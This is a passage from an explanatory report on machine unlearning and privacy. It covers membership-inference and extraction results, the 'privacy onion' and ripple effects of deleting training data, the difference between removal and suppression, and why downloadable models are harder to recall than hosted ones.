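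*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists defenses such as returning less detailed probabilities, training with differential privacy and postponing deletions. Postponing lets a developer combine many people's deletions in one update, which would make any one person's data harder to infer from the change in a simple average. Combining deletions may help less with language models, because Wu and colleagues found that the share of texts removed at once made little difference to their attack.

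### Removing one person's data can expose another's

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found a different side effect in image classifiers. Deleting the training images most exposed to membership inference made some images that had been fairly safe easy to detect. They measured how easily each of 50,000 training images could be detected, deleted the 5,000 most exposed and retrained. Before the deletion, an attack that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 images from outside the training set detected 1.5% of the training images. If the other 45,000 had stayed as safe as they were, the detection rate would have fallen to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6%.

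Deleting 5,000 images at random had no such effect. The capacity that deletion frees in the model doesn't explain the effect, because adding 5,000 unrelated odd images to use it up didn't restore the protection. The effect seems to be local; in one case, deleting ten chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on a similar image from 66% to 81%. A possible reason, based on Feldman's argument about rare groups, is that when a group has two examples and one is deleted, the model has to learn the group from the other alone. Similarly, if two men on a block share an age band in a census table and the agency drops one man's record, the other becomes the only man on the block in that band. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls some of the training records could request their deletion to expose a chosen victim.

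In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found the same pattern for email addresses in language models. They inserted Enron addresses, once each, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-2 on it. They collected the addresses the model produced in response to 25,000 prompts, deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned again from the start. The new model no longer produced them but did produce others. After four rounds, the same prompts yielded no more addresses.

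Retraining always changes a model slightly, so Borkar and colleagues also trained five models with nothing removed. Those models revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually probable in the original model, but not quite probable enough to appear in its output. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

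These experiments show that deletion can move the risk to someone who made no request and may never learn of it. They don't show that deletion makes people less safe overall, since the supply of extractable addresses eventually ran out. Adding data can do more damage. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training data, they could extract 283 by random sampling, up from 57, and some of the newly extractable addresses had already been in the smaller dataset. All these results come from fine-tuning on addresses that often share names and domains, so the effect may be weaker in pretraining. Still, they mean a privacy test applies only to the exact data the tested model was trained on.

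### Whether removal controls what a model can output

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes a text's influence out of the weights, from suppression, which stops a model or the software around it from showing certain output. They argue that most unlearning methods for language models only suppress output, and that even exact removal doesn't determine what a model can output.

Removing a person's records may not stop a model from revealing facts about them, because models generalize. If a developer removes every record about one patient, but the model has learned from thousands of similar patients, a user who types in the patient's age, address and symptoms may still get a correct guess about the illness. Users can also reintroduce a removed fact by pasting it into a prompt. Related data can also remain in the training set. The image model CommonCanvas trained on no unlicensed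 pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can draw a recognizable Mickey because its data included people's holiday photographs. The retrained model in the *Harry Potter* test scored 28.9 on questions about the novels, almost half its score before removal, perhaps partly because its remaining data included fan pages about the books.

Deleting data cannot guarantee what a model will output, but how much this matters depends on the kind of fact. A model can infer an illness from symptoms, but a model trained without any text containing a particular phone number can produce it only by a lucky guess. The inference about the illness passes the leave-one-out comparison, though the patient may still object to it.

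Imperfect removal can also reduce exposure considerably. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model again without the texts, exact recovery fell from 38.4% to 1.3% for anyone who had only the new version. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may make similar output less likely, and they recommend that regulators expect reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. They add that suppression may sometimes be enough. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not to delete the underlying information. A chatbot's filter, though, may need its own copy of the private detail to recognize it.

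### Recalling a model

A statistical agency can't recall a published table, so it has to apply any protection before publication. When NIH took its genetic statistics offline in 2008, it could prevent new downloads but not erase the copies that researchers already had.

A company that hosts a model on its own servers has more options. It can add filters while it prepares a replacement, then switch every user to the new model at once and shut down the old one. Because outsiders never hold the weights, they can't compress or retrain the model to bring hidden text back. But they can keep the old model's output, including any token probabilities the company revealed. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker who saved those probabilities could compare them with the new model's.

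Downloadable models are much closer to census tables. Users keep old copies, run them without filters and routinely compress them to four bits, the step that undid unlearning in the 2024 experiments. If the developer publishes a corrected version, people who switch to it are less likely to come across the removed text, but anyone who kept the original can compare the two to look for what was removed.
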